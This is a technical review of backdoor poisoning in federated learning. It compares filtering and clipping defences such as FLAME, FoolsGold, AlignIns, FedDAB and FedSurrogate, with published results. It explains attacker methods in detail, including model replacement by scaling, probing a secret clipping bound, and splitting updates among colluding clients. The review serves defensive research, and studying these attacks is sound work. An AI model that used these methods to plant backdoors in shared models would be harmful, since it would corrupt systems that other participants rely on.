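Nguyen and colleagues want the filter to remove the models with the strongest backdoors while sparing honest ones, and they leave the remaining backdoors to clipping and noising. In another test on the IoT data, 40 of 100 clients were malicious, with up to eight different backdoors among them. The filter rejected all 40 malicious models, and 95.2% of the models it rejected were malicious, which corresponds to 42 rejected models, two of them honest. By the estimate above, the filter also rejected 42 models when there were 25 attackers, so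 the higher precision seems to come from the larger number of attackers, not from better separation.

Abacha and colleagues tested FLAME on four image datasets against three attacks. All 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, took part in every round. In every combination of dataset and attack, FLAME detected at least 99.8% of the malicious updates but also rejected between 31.4% and 32.0% of the honest ones.

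Such a constant rate suggests that the data has little effect on it. With 20 clients, the smallest permitted cluster is 11, which leaves 9 outside. If 4 of those are malicious, the other 5 are honest, which is 31% of the 16 honest clients. An honest client with typical data may be excluded in one round and included in the next, but one with unusual data may be excluded every time, and the global model then learns nothing from it. FLAME keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it cannot detect repeated exclusions.

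### When honest clients disagree

Trusting the densest majority works as long as honest clients resemble each other more than attackers resemble anyone, which can fail with non-IID data. Suppose there are again seven clients, but four are honest (A to D) and three are attackers (X, Y and Z). The honest clients' data differ widely, while the attackers share a backdoor and lie within 0.20 of each other. A is 0.45 from the nearest attacker, B is 0.50 from A, and C and D are further out still. The first group to reach four members is X, Y, Z and A, so the filter admits all three attackers and rejects three of the four honest clients.

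Something similar happened in Nguyen and colleagues' IoT test, where 80 of 200 clients poisoned varying shares of their data and the filter caught none of them. Only 33% of the models it admitted came from honest clients, so it must have let in about 40 of the 120 honest clients along with all 80 attackers. Filtering therefore raised the attackers' share of clients from 40% to about 67%. A filter that rejects honest clients instead of attackers is worse than no filter, because it gives each remaining attacker more weight in the average.

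If attackers' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do, a server could treat similarity as a warning sign. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) uses this idea in a defence called FoolsGold. A sybil is one of several false identities that a single attacker controls. In the paper's introductory experiment, ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of a different digit, and sybils submitted updates trained on images of 1 labelled as 7. One sybil caused 35.9% of the 1s to be classified as 7s, and two caused 96.2%, since only one honest client held any 1s to counteract the sybils' updates.

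FoolsGold sums each client's updates over all rounds and measures the cosine similarity between these sums. A single update points in a somewhat random direction because the client trains on a random batch of its data. Summing over many rounds averages out this randomness but preserves the aim that sybils share. The server then lowers the learning rate of clients whose sums point the same way. FoolsGold doesn't limit the number of attackers, whereas FLAME needs an honest majority. However, each class must appear in the data of at least one honest client, and FoolsGold misses a lone attacker because no other client's sum points the same way.

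Results differ on which data suit FoolsGold. Nguyen and colleagues found that it perfectly separated malicious from benign clients on Reddit, but that none of the clients it rejected on CIFAR-10 were malicious. They attribute this to the Reddit data being highly non-IID, as FoolsGold assumes. Abacha and colleagues found the opposite pattern within CIFAR-10. When every attacker used the whole trigger, the attack success rate under FoolsGold was 0.3% with even data and 70.4% with uneven data.

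The way the data are unevenly divided among clients may explain the conflict. Honest clients have little in common when each has its own digit. But if a Dirichlet distribution divides up the classes, two honest clients may both have mostly pictures of cats, and their updates will align as closely as those of two sybils. Abacha and colleagues point out the risk that benign updates can align.

### When training is nearly finished

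FoolsGold works even when clients have IID data, although honest clients with similar data might be expected to send similar updates. A measurement in *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) helps explain why. The clients had IID datasets of equal size, yet after several rounds even the highest cosine similarity between benign updates had dropped sharply towards zero.

The paper attributes this to benign gradients shrinking to nothing as the model converges. Shrinking alone can't be the reason, because cosine similarity ignores length. A better explanation is that the part of the update that honest clients have in common shrinks faster than the random part. Write each honest update as uᵢ = s + eᵢ, where s is the common part and eᵢ comes from the client's random choice of batches. In a space with millions of dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to s, so the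 similarity between two honest updates is about

cos = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²)

This is 0.5 when s and e are equally long, and 0.1 when s is a third as long as e. Near the optimum, the clients have almost no needed changes in common, so their updates are mostly noise.

FLAME's filter works poorly at this stage because the honest clients are all about equally far apart, at a cosine distance close to 1, so they form no dense majority. Attackers who introduce a new backdoor still share a strong common direction, because their false labels contradict a well-trained model. They therefore form the densest group, and the honest clients that fill the rest of the cluster are largely random.

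Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, describe a related problem they call "late-stage failure". As updates get shorter, the distances between them shrink, and filters based on distance become less effective. Che and colleagues tested Multi-Krum with 20% of clients maliciously labelling cats as dogs. The defence worked for about 20 rounds and then failed, and the attack success rate averaged 42% over the next 30. This is only indirect evidence about FLAME's filter, since Multi-Krum uses straight-line distances and the attack had no trigger.

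One proposed remedy is to filter by training loss instead of direction late in training. Each client also reports its loss, and the theory is that an attacker's task conflicts with the main one and keeps the loss high. But the attacker controls everything its clients send, so it could presumably report a lower loss.

### Adding more measurements

The replies to these failures mostly give the filter more to look at than the angle between two whole vectors. In 2023 Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, combined three measurements for each client. These are the magnitude of its update, the sum of the absolute values of its entries (the Manhattan length), and the cosine between the client's model and the global model. For each measurement, the server adds up how much the client differs from all the others, which gives a vector x′ with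 three entries. The client's score is

δ = √(x′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x′)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of these vectors in the current round. The matrix puts the three measurements on a common scale and gives less weight to one that happens to vary a lot among all the clients. The server then removes a fixed fraction of clients with the highest scores.

Huang and colleagues tried the measurements separately and together on CIFAR-10 with uneven data. The PGD attack keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the global one, and its edge-case version also uses rare inputs, which honest clients are unlikely to have, in place of a trigger. The attack success rates were:

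| Measurements | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4% | 55.1% |
| Cosine only | 30.0% | 66.8% |
| Magnitude only | 17.8% | 54.1% |
| Manhattan only | 25.6% | 64.8% |
| Cosine and Manhattan | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| All three | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Filtering by cosine alone made both attacks more successful than having no defence. The complete FLAME defence did much better, with attack success rates of 0.6% and 5.1%. Multi-Metrics had a clearer advantage over FLAME against the distributed backdoor attack, where 40% of the participants in each round were malicious. That attack's success rate was 10.0% with Multi-Metrics and 37.2% with FLAME.

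The mathematical argument for the Manhattan length is weaker than these results. Huang and colleagues start from the fact that, in high dimensions, the gap between the nearest and farthest points is small relative to the distances themselves. They show that the absolute gap grows with the number of dimensions for Manhattan distance but not for Euclidean distance. However, Manhattan distances also grow faster, so for independent coordinates the relative gap shrinks at the same rate for both.

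They also tested the method on text, with a small recurrent network that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 5.8%, and main-task accuracy fell from 82.6% to 81.7%. FLAME's Reddit experiments also used a recurrent network, with about 20 million parameters. Both setups differ greatly from fine-tuning a large pretrained language model, whose updates may have a quite different geometry, so these results don't show how well a direction filter would work there.

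AlignIns, the defence that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks at individual parameters. Its first check is the cosine between each update and the global model. The second is for changes too small to affect that cosine. For every parameter, the server takes a vote among the clients on whether to raise or lower it:

p = sgn(Σ sgn(uᵢ))

It then takes the k largest entries of each client's update and calculates the share whose sign agrees with the vote. It checks only the largest entries because a network has many unimportant parameters whose signs are close to random.

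For each check, the server compares a client's value x with the median over all clients and divides by the standard deviation σ:

λ = (x − median) / σ

AlignIns rejects a client if either score is too far above or below zero, so a client can be rejected for agreeing unusually strongly as well as unusually weakly. It then clips the remaining updates, since neither check would reliably catch an update whose only problem is that it is too long.

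Abacha and colleagues compared AlignIns and several other defences on CIFAR-10 under the same attack, first with data distributed evenly across clients and then unevenly (α = 0.5). Every attacker used the whole trigger. The FLAME figures are for the complete defence.

| Defence | Attack success, even data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| FoolsGold | 0.3% | 70.4% |
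| AlignIns | 0.2% | 87.8% |
| FLAME | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| FedSurrogate | 0.3% | 1.6% |

AlignIns was the best of these defences with even data and the worst with uneven data. On uneven Fashion-MNIST data, it rejected a larger share of honest clients (56% to 58%) than of malicious ones (30% to 38%). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it detected at least 95.8% of the attackers. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates vary so widely with a hundred classes that a tight group of malicious ones stands out. If so, uneven data can make attackers either harder or easier to detect, depending on the kind of variation it causes.

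FedDAB, from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tries to make honest updates more alike before filtering them. Each client trains with an extra loss term that pulls the network's internal representation of an input towards the global model's and away from that of the client's previous model. Attackers can ignore this term, but ideally doing so makes them easier to spot. The server then calculates each update's average cosine similarity to all the others. It also runs a sign check like that of AlignIns, but adds the signs from the previous three rounds, since honest clients should behave consistently over time.

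Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the defence to see what each contributes. The tests used CIFAR-100 with 30% malicious clients. Averaged over four attacks, the success rates were:

| Checks in use | Mildly uneven data (α = 1.0) | More uneven data (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Signs only, largest 30% of entries | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Direction and signs, all entries | 1.8% | 6.5% |
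| Complete FedDAB | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of how much a direction check depends on the data. Against the same attacks, the check was almost sufficient when the data were mildly uneven, but let 27.9% of the trigger inputs succeed when the data were more uneven. Adding the extra loss term to the direction check alone lowered that figure to 16.4%, so making honest clients more alike helps but isn't enough by itself.

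FedDAB's thresholds are strict, rejecting any client that is one standard deviation or more from the median on either check. If honest clients' scores were normally distributed, about 32% of these clients would fail each check in a round without attackers, and about 53% would fail at least one if the checks were independent. The low attack success rates may therefore come with many false rejections.

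### Rejecting fewer honest clients

FedSurrogate is designed to reduce false rejections of honest clients. Abacha and colleagues kept HDBSCAN and FLAME's minimum cluster size, but their server clusters clients using only the five layers where their updates differ most. This first pass still rejects many honest clients, so they added a second pass that can readmit rejected clients and remove accepted ones. The server gives each client an alignment score based on a fixed set of middle and deep layers and averages it over all rounds. A client whose data makes it look unusual in one round can then recover, while evidence against a persistent attacker builds up. The paper is inconsistent about what the score means, because it describes high scores as typical of honest clients, but its procedure removes accepted clients with very high scores and readmits rejected ones with low scores.

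If the server still considers a client malicious, it replaces the five suspicious layers of that client's update with the same layers from the most similar trusted client and includes the result at a weight of 0.3. Rescued clients get a weight of 0.7. The server keeps the other layers of a malicious update because they may still contain something useful for the main task.

Across the four datasets and three attacks, FedSurrogate rejected between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest clients, compared with FLAME's 31% to 32%, and still detected at least 98.8% of malicious ones. Main-task accuracy with uneven data was correspondingly higher:

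| | No defence | FLAME | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 56.8% | 66.7% |

FLAME also adds noise to the model, so its loss of accuracy is not all due to the filter. But in FedSurrogate, the step that rescues rejected clients improved accuracy more than any other step, by 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

Abacha and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defence. One attacker trained its update to match the direction of a benign update in each layer, and its success rate stayed at or below 1.3%. Another attack poisoned only the few layers that a backdoor needs most. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 1.1% of trigger inputs, but false rejections rose to 16.4%.

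### When attackers approach half

All these cluster and median rules assume an honest majority, and Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that FLAME's filter mostly admits attackers once they outnumber honest clients. The majority has to exist in every round. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least five of the ten are malicious in about 36% of rounds, which leaves too few honest clients to form a cluster of six. With 20 malicious clients in the pool, this happens in about 2.5% of rounds. Huang and colleagues also cite the lack of an honest majority to explain why every defence in their comparison failed when half of the clients were malicious.

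Zhang and colleagues report much better results for FedDAB, with average attack success rates below 4% when half of the clients were malicious and about 14% when 70% were. It is hard to see how the rate stayed so low at 70%, because FedDAB compares every client with the median client, who would then usually be an attacker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the median shifts towards the attackers in this case.

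FedSurrogate failed before attackers made up half of the clients, even though all 20 clients took part in every round. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%. This is probably because the trusted cluster needs at least 11 members. At 35% there are 13 honest clients, so two with unusual data can fall outside the cluster without an attacker being needed to fill it. At 40% only one can, and at 45% all 11 honest clients must be in the cluster to keep attackers out.

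## Why some updates are unusually large, and how clipping limits them

A filter that compares only the directions of updates can't detect that an attacker has scaled one up, so the server has to check length separately. A backdoored update can be unusually long because the attacker multiplies it to make up for averaging, or because training on false labels moves the model further than honest training does.

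### How one client can replace the global model

Averaging dilutes a backdoored update so much that one round may not be enough to make the trigger work, and later honest updates undo part of the change. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that an attacker who only poisons its training data must take part often, and that even then the model learns the backdoor very slowly.

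They proposed an attack called model replacement that cancels out this dilution. Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and let the attacker be client n. It needs an update uₙ for which

X = Gₜ₋₁ + (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁ + uₙ) / n

Solving for uₙ gives

uₙ = n(X − Gₜ₋₁) − (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates in the last term. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that their sum is close to zero, because the honest clients' deviations start to cancel out as the global model converges. That leaves

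uₙ ≈ n(X − Gₜ₋₁)

So the attacker trains a backdoored model in the ordinary way, subtracts the global model from it, and multiplies the difference by n.

If the honest updates do not cancel, the server ends up with X + (u₁ + … + uₙ₋₁)/n, which is the backdoored model plus almost a full round of honest training. The size of this added term depends on how closely the honest updates agree. If they all have length r and are at right angles to one another, their sum has length r√(n − 1), and dividing by n leaves about 0.3r with ten clients and 0.1r with a hundred. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that participants' updates were almost at right angles. Early in training, honest updates point in more similar directions, so the added term is larger and can overwrite the backdoor.

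Their experiments fit this account. They planted the same backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round training run. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

If the server multiplies the average by a learning rate, the attacker must also allow for that. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ten clients took part in each round, but the server added only a hundredth of each update to the model, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. An attacker that doesn't know the right multiplier can increase it every round and test whether the backdoor works in the global model it receives. The multiplier need not be exact. In a word-prediction task where a multiplier of 100 replaced the model completely, smaller multipliers also gave high attack success rates, and larger ones did not ruin the model's accuracy.

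### What model replacement achieved

For CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. For word prediction, the attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". When a single attacker took part in a single round, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% on both tasks and then gradually declined. The attack did not reduce accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning without scaling failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

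Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let attackers take part whenever the server happened to pick them, and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. On word prediction, an attacker needed 0.01% of the 83,293 clients (about 8) to reach an average success rate of 50%, while a data poisoner needed 2.5% (about 2,080). The paper's introduction gives 400 for the data poisoner, which does not match 2.5%. With 100 clients picked per round, eight attackers would together be picked about once in 100 rounds.

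A backdoor triggered by a pasted pixel pattern was harder to plant than one triggered by a natural feature. The attacker needed 20,000 correctly labelled images, because with fewer the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. With that many, model replacement worked, but data poisoning left the success rate at 10%, the same as random guessing.

The attack still works on undefended systems. In Lian and colleagues' scaled-update runs, its success rate on CIFAR-10 reached 90% to 98% after the last malicious update.

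### Updates that are long without scaling

The two-gradient model also predicts length. If ρ is again the poisoned data rate and k the length of the backdoor gradient relative to the main-task gradient, the malicious update's length after one training step, relative to an honest one, is

√((1 − ρ)² + (ρk)²)

| Poisoned data rate | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
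| 20% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.58 | 5.02 |

Several of these updates are shorter than honest ones. When k = 1, the client splits its training between two unrelated tasks, and the sum of two perpendicular steps is shorter than their lengths added together. The malicious update is longer than an honest one only if k exceeds √(2/ρ − 1), where ρ is the fraction of the client's data that is poisoned. This threshold is 3 when 20% of the data is poisoned and 6.2 when 5% is.

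Length is therefore a less sensitive sign of a backdoor than direction. At a rate of 20% with k = 3, the backdoored update points 37 degrees away from an honest one but has the same length.

More local training increases the difference in length. Suppose again that the two tasks have separate optima in perpendicular directions, and that both clients train until they stop improving. The honest client's update reaches only the main-task optimum, while the malicious client's update also covers the distance to the backdoor optimum. If the backdoor optimum is k times as far away as the main-task optimum, the ratio of the malicious update's length to the honest one's approaches √(1 + k²), which is 1.4 for k = 1 and about 10 for k = 10. According to *MARS* (2025), which proposes a different kind of defence, defences that limit length assume that the backdoor optimum is usually far from the main-task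 optimum, which makes backdoor updates much longer.

Honest updates get shorter as the model converges, but inserting a new backdoor still requires a substantial change. A backdoored update that would have looked ordinary in round 10 may therefore stand out in round 1,000.

The length of the update needed depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the last word of the trigger sentence and the word that the model should predict next, and measured the update length needed for a high success rate. They scaled all the updates by the same factor, so the differences in length come from the training.

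| Last word of the trigger | Target word | Update length |
|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 89.5 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| looks | delicious | 45.7 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

The update was smaller when the target word was common or the trigger word was rare. Among the target words, "amazing" is far more common in the data than "palatable", and among the trigger words, "tastes" is much rarer than "is". This makes sense if the model already gives common words a higher probability and has learned less about what follows rare ones, so training has to change it less. Planting several backdoors in one update made it larger.

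Unscaled backdoor updates are not always long. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami et al., 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that jointly train a small network to detect intrusions. Two malicious sites added a trigger to half of their attack traffic and labelled it as normal. The server computed a reference update on a small clean dataset, and rejected any update that was more than 3.5 times as long as the reference or pointed too far away from it. The backdoor still succeeded on 100% of trigger inputs, which Aljumaily and colleagues attribute to the backdoor updates being short and well aligned with the reference.

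### How clipping works

Clipping limits the length of every update to a bound S. The server replaces each update u by

u · min(1, S / ‖u‖)

With a bound of 2, clipping multiplies an update of length 5 by 0.4, which reduces every entry by the same proportion. It leaves an update of length 1.5 unchanged.

In an example with ten equally weighted clients, honest updates have length 1, and the attacker's backdoored model is also at distance 1 from the global model. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten, averaging divides it by ten again, so the update moves the global model all the way to the backdoored one. If the server first clips the scaled update to length 1, the update moves the global model only a tenth of the way, as it would have without scaling.

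When the update is long even before scaling, clipping reduces its influence further:

| Malicious update | Distance covered without clipping | Distance covered with clipping to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, not scaled | 10% | 10% |
| Length 1, scaled tenfold | 100% | 10% |
| Length 2.15, not scaled | 10% | 4.6% |
| Length 2.15, scaled tenfold | 100% | 4.6% |

Clipping doesn't require the server to decide which clients are malicious. The server could instead reject every update above the bound, but *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is equivalent to clipping against an attacker who knows the bound, because the attacker will submit an update just below it. The two differ for honest clients, who lose all their influence under rejection if their update exceeds the bound, but only some of it under clipping.

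### Fixed bounds

The simplest method is to choose one bound for all of training. Sun and colleagues tried this on EMNIST, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, about 100 from each. The server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by certain people as 1s and to classify everyone else's 7s correctly.

The attacker was told the bound. It alternated several times between training its model and pulling it back to within a small distance of the global model. It then multiplied the resulting update by 30 to offset the averaging. With a bound of 3, the update could have a length of at most 0.1 before scaling, so the attacker had to fit the backdoor into a very small change.

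In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the attack and barely affected the main task, but a bound of 5 was too loose to stop it on its own. So the bound had to be fairly close to the length of honest updates, but it did not have to clip most of them.

Some features of the experiment favoured the defence. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the same 7s, and their training would counteract the backdoor. The backdoor also covered around 300 images in the handwriting of 30 people, and the attack became harder as the number of people increased. Attackers were much less successful when they made up less than 1% of clients.

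Bagdasaryan and colleagues had been more pessimistic about combining clipping with noise. In their word-prediction experiment, which had 1,000 participants per round, the attackers scaled their updates to stay within the bound. The attack still worked for some sentences when at least 5% of participants were malicious. A bound of 15 blocked five of the ten backdoor sentences, because planting them required longer updates. Bounds low enough to stop the attack completely also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. A rare sentence is a much easier target than 7s written by many people, because few honest clients are likely to have examples that correct it. This difference may explain much of the disagreement.

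Neither study gives a way to choose the bound in advance. The right value depends on the model, the data, the learning rate and the number of local passes, and it changes during training as honest updates get shorter. A bound that is right for the first rounds may later be several times the length of an honest update, which would let an attacker scale up a backdoored update to that length without it being clipped.

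### FLAME's median bound

FLAME sets a new bound in every round. The server takes these steps:

1. It measures how far each client's model is from the global model that it sent out, eᵢ = ‖Wᵢ − Gₜ₋₁‖. This is the length of the client's update.
2. It sets the bound to the median of these lengths, Sₜ = median(e₁, …, eₙ), over all n clients.
3. It clips the updates of the clients that passed the filter to Sₜ, and averages them.

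Nguyen and colleagues include rejected clients in the step 2 median because the filter may have rejected honest ones. In their IoT test where the filter admitted about twice as many attackers as honest clients, the attackers could have set the median of the admitted updates to whatever they wanted, but honest clients were still a majority of all the clients.

When a majority of clients are honest, the median update length lies between the shortest and longest honest lengths. To push the median above or below that range, attackers would need to control at least half of the updates, and they control fewer. Multiplying a malicious update by 10 or by 10,000 does not change the median if the update was already longer than the median.

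Attackers can still move the bound within the honest range. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious and send enormous updates. The median is then about the 50th-shortest update, which is longer than about five sixths of the 60 honest ones. If the 40 attackers send tiny updates instead, the median falls to about the tenth-shortest honest update, and the server heavily clips most honest updates. If only 20 clients are malicious and send enormous updates, the median is longer than about five eighths of the honest ones. The bound stays within the honest range for any minority of attackers, but it is close to a typical honest length only when there are few of them.

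Zhang and colleagues' FedDAB instead takes the median length over only the clients that passed its direction and sign checks. Rejected attackers can't raise or lower this bound, and if the checks remove every attacker, it is a typical honest length. But if most of the clients that pass are attackers, they can choose the bound. FLAME takes its median over all the clients, so a filter failure doesn't also disable its clipping as long as most clients are honest.

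### Fixed and median bounds compared

Nguyen and colleagues compared fixed clipping bounds with a bound set to the median update size, using IoT traffic data in which each client's data depend on the devices it observes. A fixed bound of 0.5 reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but main-task accuracy also fell to 0%. A fixed bound of 10 preserved main-task accuracy but did not stop the attack, which succeeded on 100% of trigger inputs once the poisoned data rate reached 35%. With the median, the attack success rate stayed at 0% at every rate tested and main-task accuracy remained high. They also tried half the median and one and a half times the median, and concluded that the median itself best balanced accuracy and security.

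The two fixed values they discuss differ by a factor of 20, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a well-chosen value in between might have worked. But someone would have had to find that value, and the server has no clean data or known backdoor to test candidates on. The main advantage of the median is that it doesn't require this search.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues added a fixed clipping bound of 1.0 and a fixed amount of noise to a two-cluster K-means filter. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 51.9% and main-task accuracy was 60.2% with this combination, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. The comparison gives little evidence about the bound itself, because the filter and the noise also differed.

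Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered a median bound but rejected it, saying that it greatly reduces the accuracy of the global model. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no loss on the same kind of task, next-word prediction on Reddit comments. Accuracy was 22.3% under attack with the complete FLAME defence, and 22.7% with no attack and no defence. The stage of training may matter, because a median bound shortens many honest updates, which slows learning when the model is far from convergence but has little effect when it is close. In one test on IoT data, Nguyen and colleagues started from an untrained model with only honest clients. FLAME needed 1.67 more rounds on average, and at most 4, to reach 99% of the accuracy of undefended training. However, that model was a small recurrent network for network traffic, which may recover more quickly than a large language model.

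### Other adaptive bounds

Much of the recent work on adaptive bounds comes from privacy research, where clipping limits how much any one person's data can affect the model and random noise hides the remaining effect. Choosing the bound involves a similar tradeoff there. *DP-LAC* (2026) explains that too large a bound leads to excessive noise, while too small a bound introduces severe bias.

*An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) also uses the median length, but applies it in the following round. Clients therefore know the bound before they train and can clip their own updates. If honest updates are getting shorter, the bound is slightly out of date. A malicious client could skip the clipping, so the server would still have to enforce the bound to defend against backdoors.

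Quantile clipping, which *PAC-DP* (2026) discusses as earlier work, estimates the length below which a chosen share of gradients fall. The median is the case where that share is 50%. A higher quantile clips fewer honest updates but tolerates fewer attackers. If the bound is set at the 80% quantile, for instance, attackers who make up more than 20% of clients can push it above every honest update.

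DP-LAC adjusts the clipping bound according to whether the model's loss is improving. In the first round, each client tries several bounds on its own data and privately reports the one that changes the loss least. The server starts with the bound reported most often. Later adjustments use a public validation set or, if there is none, losses that the clients report. Both options suit a setting where clients are honest and only their privacy is at stake. When clients report the losses, a malicious client could report false values to keep the bound high.

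Aljumaily and colleagues base the clipping bound on the length of an update that the server computes on its own clean data. The bound shrinks as training converges, and attackers can't influence it directly, however many clients they control. But the method requires clean data, which many servers don't have.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) addresses a weakness of clipping to the median. About half of the honest updates are shorter than the median, so a malicious update clipped to the median still outweighs them. The framework therefore clips updates longer than the median to a second, smaller bound. An attacker who knows this rule could avoid the heavier clipping by submitting an update just below the median. An honest client whose update is just above the median would also lose more influence than one whose update is just below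 it.

### Clipping leaves direction unchanged

Clipping multiplies the whole update by one number, so its backdoor and main-task parts shrink by the same proportion. At a poisoned data rate of 20% with k = 10, the malicious update has a main-task part of 0.8 and a backdoor part of 2.0. Clipping the update to length 1 reduces these to 0.37 and 0.93, but the update still points 68 degrees away from the honest direction. If k is 3 instead, the update already has length 1, so clipping leaves its backdoor part of 0.6 unchanged.

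Aljumaily and colleagues measured what happens to a backdoor that doesn't rely on scaling. They added a step that clips accepted updates to the length of the server's reference update. The attack success rates, averaged over ten repetitions, were:

| Malicious update | Rejection rules only | Rejection rules and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Not scaled | 100% | 99.3% |
| Scaled by three | 87.2% | 4.8% |

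Clipping made almost no difference to the unscaled attack. Both malicious sites took part in all 30 rounds, so even small contributions had time to add up.

Clipping alone can't explain why the scaled attack failed when updates were clipped. If the server clips an update and a tripled copy of it to the same bound, the tripled copy ends up at least as long and points the same way, so it should plant the backdoor at least as well. The rule that rejects updates for their length probably accounts for much of the result. Honest updates were typically 1.22 times as long as the reference in the first rounds. A backdoored update of that length would be 3.66 times as long as the reference after tripling, just over the limit of 3.5. The few tripled updates that passed may have been strong enough to plant the backdoor until clipping shortened them.

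*FAROS* (2026) compares different attacks on a defence known as Weak-DP, which clips updates and adds a small amount of noise. Its attack success rates were:

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Model replacement | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| EMNIST | Constrain-and-scale | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| EMNIST | Edge-case PGD | 88.4% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 65.2% | 19.1% |
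| CIFAR-10 | Constrain-and-scale | 13.9% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge-case PGD | 63.7% | 15.8% |

On EMNIST, the defence worked well against model replacement, which depends on very long updates, but hardly worked against the two attacks that limit how far the malicious model departs from the global one. The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10, where edge-case PGD also became much less successful. But main-task accuracy in that test fell from 88.2% to 72.1%, so the defence damaged the model in general. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of clipping and noise.

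Limiting an update's length gives no protection if the attacker can choose a harmful enough direction. Aljumaily and colleagues tested this with an attack meant to ruin the model instead of planting a backdoor. Three of the ten sites sent updates at 95% of the permitted length, in the direction that increases the loss. When the server checked only length, the detector's macro-F1 (its average F1 score across classes) fell from 0.706 to 0.039, slightly below the 0.046 it reached with no defence. Adding a check on direction kept the score at 0.571.

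### Malicious clients add up

A bound limits each client, not the attacker as a whole. If z of n clients are malicious and all send the same update at the bound S, together they move the global model by

zS / n

With ten clients and a clipping bound of 1, one attacker can move the model by up to 0.1 per round, and three can move it by up to 0.3. Aljumaily and colleagues prove the corresponding upper limit for their protocol and point out that it gets weaker when the server rejects honest clients, because the server averages only the accepted updates. If a filter accepts six of the ten clients, including all three attackers, the attackers can move the model by up to 0.5 per round.

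Attackers who cooperate can divide one large update into several that each stay within the clipping bound. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 5 malicious clients among 100 could send updates of normal length and still reach a success rate of 50% on word prediction. If the server keeps the bound secret, an attacker can train a few models on its own data to see how long honest updates usually are. It can also estimate the bound by having one of its clients submit longer and longer updates until the server bans that client.

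A single attacker can achieve the same over time. In the ten-client example, each malicious update at the bound moves the global model a tenth of the way to the backdoored model, so ten such updates would take it all the way if honest clients reversed none of the change. How much they reverse depends on the backdoor and on how often the attacker takes part. In the worst-case tests in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one malicious client out of 20 was enough to defeat a fixed bound.

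### Honest clients lose influence too

When the clipping bound is set to the median update size, almost half of the clients' updates exceed it in every round, even if nobody is attacking. Clients with unusual data are more likely to exceed it, because the global model fits their data less well and training on that data changes the model more.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how strongly an update's length depends on a site's data. In runs without attackers, they varied the limit above which the server rejects an update, set as a multiple of the reference length. "Typical" sites are the third whose traffic mix is closest to that of the server's clean data, and "unusual" sites are the third whose mix is furthest from it.

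| Limit | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Unusual sites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

These figures are for rejection, and clipping would have shortened the same updates instead of discarding them, but they still show whose updates a tight bound affects most. Other sites can sometimes learn the most from the unusual ones, which may have seen kinds of attack that are rare elsewhere.

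Clipping some honest clients more than others also changes the direction of the average. Suppose one client's update has length 1 and points east, and another's has length 3 and points north. Their average points 72 degrees north of east. If the server clips both to length 1, that angle falls to 45 degrees, and the global model learns less from the second client's data. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) describes the same effect when clients clip the gradients of individual training examples, and warns that the resulting error can affect convergence.

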